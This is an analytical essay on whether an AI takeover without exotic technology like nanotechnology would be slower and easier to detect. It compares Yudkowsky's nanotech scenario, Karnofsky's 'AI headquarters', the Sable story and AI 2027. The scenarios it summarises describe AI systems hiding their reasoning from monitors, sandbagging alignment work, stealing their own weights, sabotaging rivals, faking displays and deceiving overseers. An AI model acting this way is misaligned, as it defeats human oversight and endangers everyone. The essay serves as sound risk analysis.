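# Would an AI takeover without exotic technology be slower and easier to see coming?

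## What did exotic technology contribute to the argument for a sudden takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world, irreversibly and against human wishes. People who worry about a takeover argue that developers may build AI systems whose goals differ from the ones they intended, and that some of those systems may become able to overpower humanity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, defines the risk by the same two conditions. How fast a takeover would go, and whether anyone would see it coming, depends mostly on what the AI systems would use to overpower humanity.

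Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A reference entry on the term, *Decisive strategic advantage*, notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because a ruler must also withstand attack. When Katja Grace (2014) opened an online discussion of this part of the book in *Superintelligence 7*, readers applied the definition to the American monopoly on the atom bomb after 1945. One thought that the United States could have ruled the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of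 its territory and army, and most of its factories, in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. If the second reader was right, even a weapon that nobody else has can fail to provide a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom also sketched how a takeover might go, and *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarises the sequence. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities quickly grow far beyond human ones. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping from human control if need be, and finally acts in the open. The secret part is the preparation phase, in which an AI gathers money, computers, machines, access and helpers, and the open, hostile part is the final strike. The point of no return is the moment, somewhere in this sequence,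 after which humans can no longer prevent the takeover, whether or not they know it.

In the sudden-takeover model, the AI prepares quickly and undetected, so the final strike is the first thing anyone notices. Bostrom's sequence does not by itself guarantee this, because secret preparation might take ten years and people might discover it in the third. A case for sudden takeover therefore has to include a reason why the AI would need so little time and equipment, and for many years that reason was nanotechnology.

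### The nanotechnology scenario

In this debate, an exotic technology is one that does not exist yet and would decide a conflict by itself. The usual example is molecular nanotechnology, which would use hypothetical machines to build things, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and worked out its physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Bostrom (2009) thought it might make possible weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or biological agents.

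Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), joined this idea to AI. The early version of his scenario appears in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). In it, an AI learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins for a chosen purpose. It e-mails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and post them. It gets one person to mix the vials through payment, blackmail or deception. The mixture forms a crude machine, something like a ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins), which takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. This machine builds a better one, and further rounds of improvement lead to self-replicating nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined that the whole process might take about a week.

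The best-known version appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities). This version still involves a mail order, but the end product is now "diamondoid bacteria", tiny devices made of diamond-like material that feed on sunlight and air. They multiply, spread through the atmosphere, hide in human bloodstreams and kill everyone at a set time. The only person involved is an unwitting helper, who doesn't know they are working for an AI, rather than a witting helper, who knows that the work serves an AI's bid for power.

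Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound" model because he argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could do at least this much and might well find something better. That makes the scenario hard to refute, since finding a flaw in one design doesn't rule out others that a better mind might think of. But the lower bound itself has to be achievable. Yudkowsky based it on analyses of what is physically possible, and a physically possible machine may still take decades to build. Most of the later dispute is about whether what is possible could also be achieved quickly.

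The speed in the scenario comes from self-copying. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that factories of the kind Drexler described could double in number every hour. Thirty doublings, which multiply any population by about a billion, would then take a little over a day. Many strains of algae, which the supplement presents as natural solar-powered factories, need ten to twenty hours per doubling, so a billionfold increase takes them roughly two to four weeks under good conditions. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post defending the fast view, cites an estimate of five weeks per doubling for factories in which ordinary robots build more robots and more factories. At that rate, thirty doublings take nearly three years. Shortages of material and energy, which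 these figures ignore, would slow all three, but the gap between a day and three years accounts for most of the difference between a sudden takeover and a gradual one.

### The five jobs of nanotechnology

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives the fullest account of what exotic technology contributes to the argument, though its author wanted to do without it. The post lists five roles the technology plays and explains what an AI would lose without each.

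First, exotic technology would let an AI hide its preparations, because machines too small to see can multiply unnoticed until the final strike. If the AI had to build ordinary factories instead, the author expects that humans would see the construction and attack it before it was complete.

Nanotechnology also lets the AI kill everyone at once. Slower weapons leave survivors who have time to retaliate and could bomb data centres, cut the power or use shutdown codes.

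Exotic technology would also free the AI from depending on humans. Today's AI runs on electricity, chips and repairs that people supply, so an AI that wiped out humanity with no replacement for human labour would soon stop running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, uses the term self-sufficient AI for systems that could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. In the nanotechnology story, the AI becomes self-sufficient with little extra work, because the machines that kill people can also build power plants. Without those machines, the AI would need mines, chip factories and a robot workforce before it could wipe out humanity and keep running.

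Fourth, exotic technology makes construction fast. The post allows a few weeks for the laboratories to synthesise the DNA and a few days for the first round of copying. The first AI to get that far gains a large lead over everyone else. Without fast construction, it would have to keep that lead through a building programme while rivals kept working.

The last contribution is computing power. The author supposes that nanotechnology would supply far more of it than chips do, enough to raise a mildly superhuman AI to a level that no other system could match. An AI confined to ordinary chips stays in a small number of vulnerable buildings, and other AIs soon catch up with it.

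The list rests on plausibility rather than measurements, and its five entries are not equally relevant to takeover. The author set out to explain how AI could kill everybody, but concedes that an AI could become the sole ruling power by enslaving people, without any robots. Such an AI would not need to kill everyone at once and could leave human staff running the power stations. Without nanotechnology, it would still lose the concealment, fast construction and computing lead that made the takeover sudden. Removing nanotechnology therefore weakens the argument for quick extinction more than the argument for takeover, and it leaves a ruling AI dependent on people who might stop cooperating.

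The author also noticed that each job gives humans a chance to defend themselves. Governments could close DNA-synthesis laboratories, for example, or develop methods for detecting nanomachines. So even the classic scenario had a preparation phase that involved an outside supplier, but it was too short, and too much like routine laboratory business, for anyone to react.

A low-tech route to takeover uses only existing technologies or modest extensions of them. The post sketches one in which an AI secretly gains control of a single country. The author allows about a year for building robots there and admits that hiding them could be difficult.

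### Why confidence in the technology fell

In the early 2000s, a small group of scientists led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle tried to build what Drexler had described. The group, called the Nanofactory Collaboration, chose to work with diamondoid, a family of very stiff carbon cages, and planned four stages. They would first place atoms on a diamond surface with a mechanical tool, then assemble complex structures under program control, then run many such tools in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory able to make almost anything, including another nanofactory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without depositing even a few carbon atoms on diamond.

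A computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale reviewed the record in 2023 and found that nearly all of the project's output was theoretical. One representative paper examined a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a surface. A tool at this scale has to bond to the atoms it carries, then break that bond to release them. The calculations showed that pulling the carbon pair back off the surface would take less energy than leaving it there. In simulation, the germanium version of the tool failed four times out of five and the silicon version failed every time. Two tools that touched would also fuse and become useless. A later paper claimed reliable success for the germanium tool based on a better simulation, but the physicist found that result hard to believe.

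Only one experimental team took part. Its leader, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, joined the project as a critic after a 2004 debate with a supporter of Drexler's ideas. His team started on diamond in 2008 and in ten months got only a few poorly resolved images from an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine tip. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Without a sharp image, nobody could have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team moved to silicon and had more success, using mechanical force to operate a switch a few atoms wide. When asked about Yudkowsky's scenario in 2023, Moriarty replied that it was a very long way off. He said that in the 33 years since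 physicists first moved single atoms, nobody had used such instruments to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

The physicist guessed that Drexler's machines are at least sixty years away at the current pace of research, if they ever come, and recalled that in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected them by 2010.

The project's record makes the timetable for molecular nanotechnology less credible. Messy practical problems that the theorists had not foreseen stopped the work, and an AI designing everything in advance from simulations would have to foresee them all. The record does not show that the technology is impossible, since it comes from one underfunded project with one laboratory and one difficult material, and the physicist did not say that it is.

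A defender of the scenario replied that the test should be whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years, not how much progress human scientists have made. The superintelligences would bring many times more insight, computing and experiment to it than humanity has so far. Nobody knows how much more it needs, the defender argued, so estimates should spread the uncertainty over many orders of magnitude. The defender put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like technology at about 50 per cent, but of a diamondoid one at only about 5 per cent. Both sides admitted that their numbers were guesses.

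They disagreed mainly over experiments. The physicist argued that if the AI employs people in a laboratory, the work goes at human pace, and if it wants an automated laboratory, people have to build that first. The defender thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or at most a couple of years, for superintelligences with an obedient nation at their command. The physicist doubted that such a nation would keep the secret. Under questioning, the defender also said he or she had never claimed that the AIs would work covertly, and did not think nanotechnology had to come before the takeover. With these concessions, the defence may save the case for the technology, but it does little to support the sudden takeover, in which a lone AI had to build the machines in secret and before anything else.

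Yudkowsky no longer treats nanotechnology as the means by which an AI would win, but he still thinks a superintelligence could probably develop it. In the supplement, he and Soares describe the task as mostly a matter of thinking and expect the testing phase to be fairly short. They write that an AI with a lead of only months could use the technology to destroy all its competitors, human or artificial. But they add that this guess "isn't critical to the argument", and that the takeover story in Part II of the book deliberately gives its AI no general ability to build with atomic precision. They have not dropped the claim of speed. According to the supplement's page for chapter 6, *We'd Lose*, the book discusses whether a decisive technological advantage would take long to develop, and Yudkowsky and Soares still think the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence finds some technology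 at least as powerful as nanotechnology.

### The critics' argument in five steps

Suppose that no such technology arrives in time. A critic of the sudden-takeover model can then reason as follows.

1. Without a decisive technology, an AI must accumulate resources before it can win.
2. Accumulating them takes a long time and needs people.
3. The process leaves signs.
4. People notice the signs and understand them.
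5. They act in time.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did some arithmetic on the first step in Grace's discussion. If AI made a team with an annual budget of a billion dollars a thousand times more productive, the team would command the equivalent of a trillion dollars a year, less than the world's military spending. Even a ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest share of world output. Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

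Another participant objected that an AI need not outproduce the world. It might gain control of something small and well chosen, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI firm's assets than to let the firm plunder them. So the first step is open to dispute, but the two disagreed about which resources an AI would need and how it would get them, and neither described a way for it to win without any.

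A warning sign is an observable event or quantity that is more likely if a takeover is being prepared than if it is not. The warning window is the time between the first warning sign that someone could notice, at time *s*, and the point of no return, at time *p*. The fifth step holds only if this window, *p* − *s*, is longer than people need to notice the sign, agree on its meaning and act effectively. The length of the preparation phase does not directly determine whether it is. Five years of preparation give no protection if everything visible in the first four and a half looks like ordinary business, while six months might be enough if the first sign is unmistakable.

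Each step also depends on the ones before it, so a claim that requires more steps is less likely to hold. The critics' claim that a takeover would be "slower" requires the first two steps, "easier to see coming" requires the first four, and "we would stop it" requires all five. If, for illustration, each step had a probability of 80 per cent given that the earlier ones held, these claims would have probabilities of 64, 41 and 33 per cent. A defender of the sudden takeover has to refute only one step to block the last claim, and may accept that preparation takes years while denying that anybody would understand what they saw.

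Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* relies heavily on the claim that humanity must get alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) right on the first critical try, because a failure kills everyone. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggested that humans might get two or three tries if the AI is only somewhat superhuman and has nothing better than robot factories. That would weaken the argument for a sudden takeover. But the commenter also warned that using those tries would be hard to coordinate, especially with the AI already advising political leaders.

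### Was the mechanism ever more than an illustration?

Anyone who has followed the argument from 2008 to 2025 may suspect a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest, easily defended one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity would fall in a single stroke with no warning. The modest claim is that an opponent much cleverer than we are would find some way to win. Nanotechnology connected the two. The charge is that defenders, when pressed about diamond surfaces and sticking tools, drop the mechanism and defend only the modest claim, then go on talking as if they had still shown that the takeover would be sudden.

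*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* starts with nanobots, falls back to organisms engineered to build large machines, and then to robot factories that copy themselves. It argues that even these factories have "very similar practical implications". That may well be true of the final result, but it is doubtful for how much warning people would get. The author concedes that growth slows as the machines get larger and puts the dangerous stage of robot factories a few years out, but argues that the AI could build the first ones in secret and that events would then move quickly. One commenter thought people would quickly notice factories with robotic guards. Another asked why anyone should expect to skip the long intermediate stage in which the machines copy most of their parts and buy the rest.

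Defenders of the argument answer that nanotechnology was only ever an example, so refuting a particular design does not refute the general claim. The text of *AGI Ruin* supports them on nanotechnology's role. Yudkowsky first claims that a sufficiently powerful mind with some channel to the outside world will not find it hard to gain overwhelming capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. He then offers nanotechnology as the concrete example he usually gives. A later summary of the case, *the basic reasons i expect agi ruin*, opens with the power of general intelligence and the expectation that AI able to do science will outperform humans at once or very soon.

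The answer meets the charge of bad faith but leaves a problem with the argument itself. An example supports a general claim only through the features it shares with other cases, and speed and invisibility were particular to this one. One of the readers in Grace's discussion compared a decisive advantage to a game of chess between a grandmaster and a far stronger machine. The machine wins without any sudden blow, and the grandmaster watches the position get worse move by move. We can be confident that the machine will win without knowing how many moves it will take or how early its opponent will know. Anyone who argues that a takeover without exotic technology would be sudden therefore needs another reason to think so.

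## What happens in takeover scenarios that do without exotic technology?

Several writers have written stories about an AI taking over by low-tech means. Most meant them as illustrations, and an author can let an AI succeed as quickly as the plot requires. The stories are still useful because they show how much time people who take the danger seriously think an AI would need, and what they rely on to keep that time short. The two most important moments in each story are the first hostile step, when the AI starts working against its makers to gain power, and the point of no return. The final strike may come years after both.

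### Building in secret

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* sets its scenario in a world where nanotechnology and an AI with an IQ above 1000 are impossible, since many readers find both hard to believe. The AI first gains control of one country, perhaps by advising a puppet who wins an election, running a system of electronic government or staging a military coup. The author doubts that it would start by seizing nuclear weapons, since the people who guard them are cautious and afraid of hackers, but an AI that rules the country gets the weapons anyway. It stops at one country because a method that works on a dictator may fail in a democracy, and it would struggle to carry out several such plots at once.

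Robots then build more robots for about a year. Chip factories are the main difficulty. Much of the construction goes underground, which hides it but cuts it off from solar energy. Meanwhile, the AI hacks targets abroad, partly to slow down other AIs and partly to stop anyone from finding its hidden economy. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones. The author gives no figure for how long it takes to gain control of the country or carry out the attack, or for the number of human accomplices. Presumably at least some of the people fronting for the AI would know they were working for it.

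The country is most exposed to outside strikes while the robots are building, so discovery during that year could end the plan. A year also looks optimistic, because the author wants the robot economy to grow to a size comparable with the world economy. A country that starts with one per cent of world output would have to grow a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings, so each doubling could last no more than about eight weeks. The five-week estimate for robot factories in *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* would just about allow this if the country's entire economy were robotic from the start. The author also admits that the pause for construction would give other AIs time to take over countries of their own, which might leave the world with two or more AI powers.

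A commenter on Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* preferred a scenario in which the AI works through companies that it secretly controls. The AI escapes during training, hides in cloud computing services and sabotages any training run that might produce a rival, so that the results look plausible but disappointing. Over a couple of years it uses fake identities to set up companies with human employees. One company makes unusually good humanoid robots, and another builds a small supercomputer that runs on geothermal power, so that the AI no longer needs stolen computing. Once its machines can survive for a short time without people, it kills everyone and rebuilds industry from what they leave behind.

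The commenter conceded that this "is not fast" and that the AI would probably need at least one or two years before it could attack. In the meantime, the public would notice only that new AI models were less exciting than the previous ones. Nobody would have to help the AI knowingly, because the employees would think they worked for ordinary firms. Another participant replied that people would have to overlook a saboteur inside every powerful computing system for years. This participant also thought that a few surviving machines would not be enough, since robots would have to do almost every job in the manufacturing economy. The participant expected that a company that automated that much within a year would alarm anyone who worries about AI.

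### Human allies and an "AI headquarters"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people if there were enough of them. He assumed that it takes about 10³⁰ calculations to train the first AI that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer, and about 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run one copy. The computing power used for training would then be enough for 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years, which the developer could divide among several hundred million copies running for about a year each. Those copies would equal between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more hardware until they numbered billions.

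Karnofsky then supposes that these AIs want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate with each other. They are vulnerable because they run on servers. If everyone realised what they were planning, people could attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property they control where they can safely run servers and factories.

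AIs could get a secure headquarters through human allies, whom they might win over by deception, by blackmail or by sincerely promising them better treatment once AIs are in charge. The allies rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the headquarters is officially human property and the authorities have little reason to look at it. AIs might also exploit security holes to fake the records of their work, so that a company believes its servers are earning money while the AIs use them for their own purposes. Or the AIs might make a deal with a government. From a secure base, they can earn more, build more, develop weapons and have people manufacture robots with hidden back doors.

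This story depends more openly than any of the others on people who knowingly help the AIs, since a promise of good treatment under AI rule makes sense only to someone who knows that the AIs intend to rule. Karnofsky does not say how many allies the AIs would need, and he gives no timeline. Several hundred million AI workers could do a great deal of research and trading in a year, but we can't infer much from their number about how quickly they could obtain land, machines and factories that humans still own.

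Karnofsky expects outsiders to see many warning signs but doubts that these would be enough. He imagines scattered incidents in which AIs misbehave and, later, a headquarters whose AIs are clearly seeking autonomy and gathering resources. He thinks the full scale of the threat could still be unclear, and that governments might hesitate to attack a well-armed headquarters, as they hesitate today to attack many fairly small countries.

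He also considers a world in which people deploy very few AIs. A single AI might then hack into enough servers to copy itself a few times, recruit a few allies and start earning money. This could look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. But the AI would depend heavily on these few allies, and one who confessed early could do it far more damage than in the scenario where millions of copies already work across the economy.

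### Sable and the plague

The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins in secret and becomes very public by the middle. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable and sets it to work overnight on hard mathematical problems. Sable runs for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Its reasoning changes so much during the run that the company's monitoring systems no longer recognise thoughts of escape. Sable works out that Galvanic will use the night's results for further training, so it solves some of the problems in a way that will pass its plans on to future versions of itself. According to passages from the book in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to a video version of the story, Sable could also have proved the Riemann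 Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It chooses not to because a proof would attract too much attention.

Galvanic notices nothing and releases Sable to corporate customers a few days later. Copies on different networks begin to coordinate. They steal the file that contains the model and get access to 2,000 GPUs through some mix of theft, fraud and blackmail. Galvanic is about to release a smaller version to the public, and the copies replace it with one they designed. For two months this public version, Sable-mini, gathers money and people. It befriends lonely users, works as an online freelancer, supplies criminal groups with software and has an intermediary put advanced robots in a remote barn. After another three months its main concern is rival AIs, and it sabotages the companies developing them.

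Sable then designs a virus that causes a mild illness and, about a month later, cancer. The virus spreads from a laboratory in San Francisco after a researcher there follows an AI's suggestion, and the police arrest him. Patients need individual treatments that only Sable-mini can work out quickly, so humanity gives it every GPU in the world. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the population has died and people have stopped resisting automation. Factories make humanoid robots to replace the workers who are still dying. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own mind well enough to make itself superintelligent. Within about a week it has the beginnings of nanotechnology, but by then it has no human opponents left.

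The study guide identifies no point of no return. The outbreak is the best candidate, because anyone who switched Sable off afterwards would be condemning the patients. If the outbreak is that point, the stated intervals from the first hostile step add up to about five months, plus unstated gaps around the two product releases. Before the outbreak, investigators might have found stolen cryptocurrency, altered logs or a suspicious run of failures at rival companies. After it, everybody could see the catastrophe, but a human suspect was in custody and the AI seemed to be saving lives.

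Sable has many helpers in those five months, including bribed researchers and members of an AI cult, but the summary mentions none who knew it was taking over the world. Being discovered would have hurt Sable most in the first days, before the model file was stolen, when Galvanic could still have withdrawn the product. Once an unmonitored copy was running on its own hardware, people would also have had to find that copy.

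Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that a takeover has to take this long. In a supplement to the book, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they call the plot "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios". They write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that the story could have jumped from the overnight test to the superintelligence. They compare this jump to the morning in August 1945 when the world learned that an atomic bomb had destroyed a Japanese city. The comparison is better evidence that preparation can be hidden than that it can be quick, because the bomb surprised the public after years of secret work at large industrial sites. Shortening the story would also bring back the model that the book's longer plot avoids, in which one sudden jump in ability leads to a new technology.

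One reviewer of the book objected that even the slow version depends on a convenient invention. In the story, a new technique makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more chips at once, which is why a single AI becomes dangerous overnight. The reviewer expected several competing systems to improve gradually over years. AI in Context partly answered this objection in a video that removes the invention. Its Sable is a more capable version of today's language models, which runs as many separate copies and reasons in ordinary text. AI in Context concluded that a dangerous scenario may not need any breakthrough in design. However, the change puts the AI at a disadvantage, because people can read reasoning written in ordinary text.

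### Power that humans hand over

A forum post replying to sceptics who found extinction by AI inconceivable describes a takeover without hidden factories. In it, an AI advises an AI company on how to spend its money and train its models. The company prospers without understanding the adviser, and keeps it secret for ordinary commercial reasons. The adviser hacks into rival laboratories and installs copies of itself in their best systems, or perhaps makes a deal with the AIs already there. Some firms become alarmed and switch their advisers off, but then fall behind those that don't. The AIs persuade a laboratory to let them build useful robots, and within a few years Russia, China and the United States all run their economies and armies on such robots.

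By this stage, people can follow events only with AI's help, and the information on their screens is false. The deception is modeled on Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing technicians normal readings. The AIs have won before they harm anyone. The author thinks the hard part of the plan is automating the economy, not killing people.

The story has no set timeline and could take days, months or years, even twenty years. Slowness matters only because it gives humans more opportunity to cooperate and hold back AI development. The takeover doesn't require anyone to serve the AIs knowingly, and anyone can watch the robots arrive. Exposing one corrupted adviser would not end it, because each competitor would still have a reason to keep its own adviser. The competitors would have to give up their advisers together.

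*AI 2027* tells a similar story with specific dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. The takeover happens in one of its two endings, called "race". A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses its AIs to speed up AI research. By September 2027 its best model, Agent-4, runs as 300,000 copies, each a better AI researcher than any human. Agent-4 is supposed to help make its successor obey OpenBrain, but it secretly holds back some of that work and plans a successor loyal to Agent-4.

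OpenBrain's researchers catch it almost at once. An older model finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes of its internal states also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The researchers write a memo, and in October someone leaks it to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. But each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and quick fixes make the warning signs disappear.

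In November Agent-4 completes its successor, Agent-5, and by December members of the Cabinet and military leaders are consulting it for hours a day. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits and makes itself more useful. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The point of no return therefore comes no more than four months after the first hostile step.

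The factories come later, in 2028, when Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons and China's AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both governments create special economic zones with almost no red tape. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. Humans believe it guarantees peace, but it serves a bargain between the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

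No human in *AI 2027* knowingly helps an AI try to take power. *AI 2027* claims that its plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Its robots also multiply more slowly than those in the secret-country scenario. *AI 2027* estimates that the zones' 2028 economy would take about a year to double without outside trade. At that rate, the secret country's hundredfold growth would take more than six years.

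In this scenario, unlike in the others, people discover the threat in time but still fail to stop the takeover. The other ending begins at the same committee meeting, where the vote would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes that ending, in which OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

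### What the scenarios have in common

The table sets out how each story answers the same questions. Where an author gives no figure, the table says so.

| Scenario | First hostile step to point of no return | Who builds the physical base | Witting helpers | What outsiders could see | When discovery could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret country | About a year of building; no figure for gaining the country | Robots that build robots | Probably some; no number | Very large construction works, partly underground | During the building year |
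| Commenter's hidden companies | At least one or two years | Employees of the AI's companies, then robots | None | Disappointing new AI models, a remarkable robot firm | Until the AI's machines can run without people |
| Karnofsky | No figure | Human allies, and workers who make robots with back doors | Yes; no number | Scattered incidents, then a growing AI-run site | Before a headquarters is secure |
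| Sable | About five months plus unstated gaps, if the outbreak is the point of no return | Companies that replace dead workers with robots | None mentioned | Thefts and sabotage, then a plague | Best chance before the model file leaves Galvanic |
| AI advisers | No figure; "days, months, or years" | Companies and governments, for profit | None | Advisers that nobody understands, rapid automation | Only if competitors act together |
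| *AI 2027* | Up to four months | Well-paid workers and robots, after the point of no return | None | A leaked memo with evidence of deception | At the committee's vote in October 2027 |

Secrecy alone does little to speed up a takeover. The two AIs that have to hide whole factories or companies need at least a year, and they have to stay hidden throughout. Sable needs only a few months of secrecy because it hides small things at first, such as a file, some money and 2,000 chips. Large-scale robot production starts only when a desperate public wants it.

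Most of the time saved in this scenario comes from humans building the robot economy willingly, because companies want profits, governments want weapons, and displaced workers want wages. A reader of the secret-country scenario raised the same point as an objection, arguing that secrecy was unnecessary. In the reader's view, human companies would gladly trade with a growing robot sector and help with whatever it could not yet do, until it could outbid people for land, security services and political influence.

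These scenarios partly support the critics, because takeover without exotic technology looks slower even in stories by people who expect a takeover. Wherever the scenarios give dates, the physical base takes at least a year to build, and in *AI 2027* nearly three years pass between Agent-4's first sabotage and the final strike. But the writers chose these durations, so they are not independent measurements, and Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose a long one.

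The warning window in *AI 2027*, *p* − *s*, is at most four months, because the first noticeable sign appears in September 2027 and the point of no return follows by the end of December. The million robots a month are impossible to miss, but they arrive when humans can no longer do anything about them. The four-month figure is uncertain, because the authors think the AI progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. If the window scaled in proportion, it would last from a little over three weeks to twenty months.

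In a takeover that relies on willing humans, the AI also doesn't need to hide its factories, as long as nobody finds out, or nobody accepts, that it is disloyal. Critics can't use the size of the factories to settle whether an AI could keep its disloyalty hidden.

### Would the defenders have the same technology?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted the scenario's fast timetable for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. The scenario's graphics show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argued that a world capable of this should also be able to protect itself against disease. He added that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest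 can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

Buterin estimated how much biological defences could reduce the spread of airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four, quick tests so that infected people can isolate by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of one and a half. Together, these would give an eighteenfold reduction. His overall estimate was ten to twenty times, which he considered enough to stop even measles from spreading. This holds at the upper end of his range, because a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an eighteenfold reduction would bring that number down to one or less. A tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease would still spread.

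Buterin thought that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, but that the AI could no longer count on a clean victory. Consensus-1 already holds a very strong position in 2030, so a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter it from trying. On this view, defenders could deter the final strike by making it too risky for the AI, even if they couldn't win a war against it.

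Buterin himself says the defences would work only if physical security is run by local authorities that the leading AI does not control, the AI cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and it does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He was fairly hopeful about hacking. An attacker with sole access to a superhuman tool for finding software flaws will do great damage, but if such tools are widely available, developers can find the flaws before they release the software. He acknowledged that most experts are less optimistic. He wanted people to have their own loyal AIs to protect them against persuasion. A person facing a brilliant manipulator would then have the help of a slightly less brilliant adviser, and it might be enough to provide these AIs to politicians, civil servants and programmers in time.

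On the discussion page *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that the loyal advisers do not exist in the race ending because nobody in that story has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He argued that if a small company discovered how in 2028, it would be too late, and OpenBrain's AIs might sabotage the work. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, added that all the best defensive technology would come from the AIs planning the takeover. They could fail to produce technology that would hinder the takeover, or produce a poor version of it.

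Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wondered whether they could do that without giving themselves away. If OpenBrain's staff asked the AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and asked human experts for their own list, any good idea that only the experts included would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo thought people would find such evidence too ambiguous to act on. As a parallel, he suggested that outside experts could easily list ten reforms to stop OpenAI from concentrating power, and that the company was quite plausibly making none of them, yet hardly anyone treated this as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden answered that pressure from nearly everyone would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed, but he expected OpenBrain's leaders to trust their AI and only a few junior employees to have doubts.

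Buterin and AI 2027 focus partly on different dates. Buterin's defences are meant to defeat a strike in 2030, while AI 2027 places the loss of human control at the end of 2027. If that earlier date is right, filters and sensors come too late, because the AI already guides the people who would order them. But if independent cities, countries or companies could still build such defences in 2028 and 2029, then December 2027 was not the point of no return, and the warning window was much longer than four months. Buterin's objection therefore succeeds only if some capable group stays outside the leading AI's influence.

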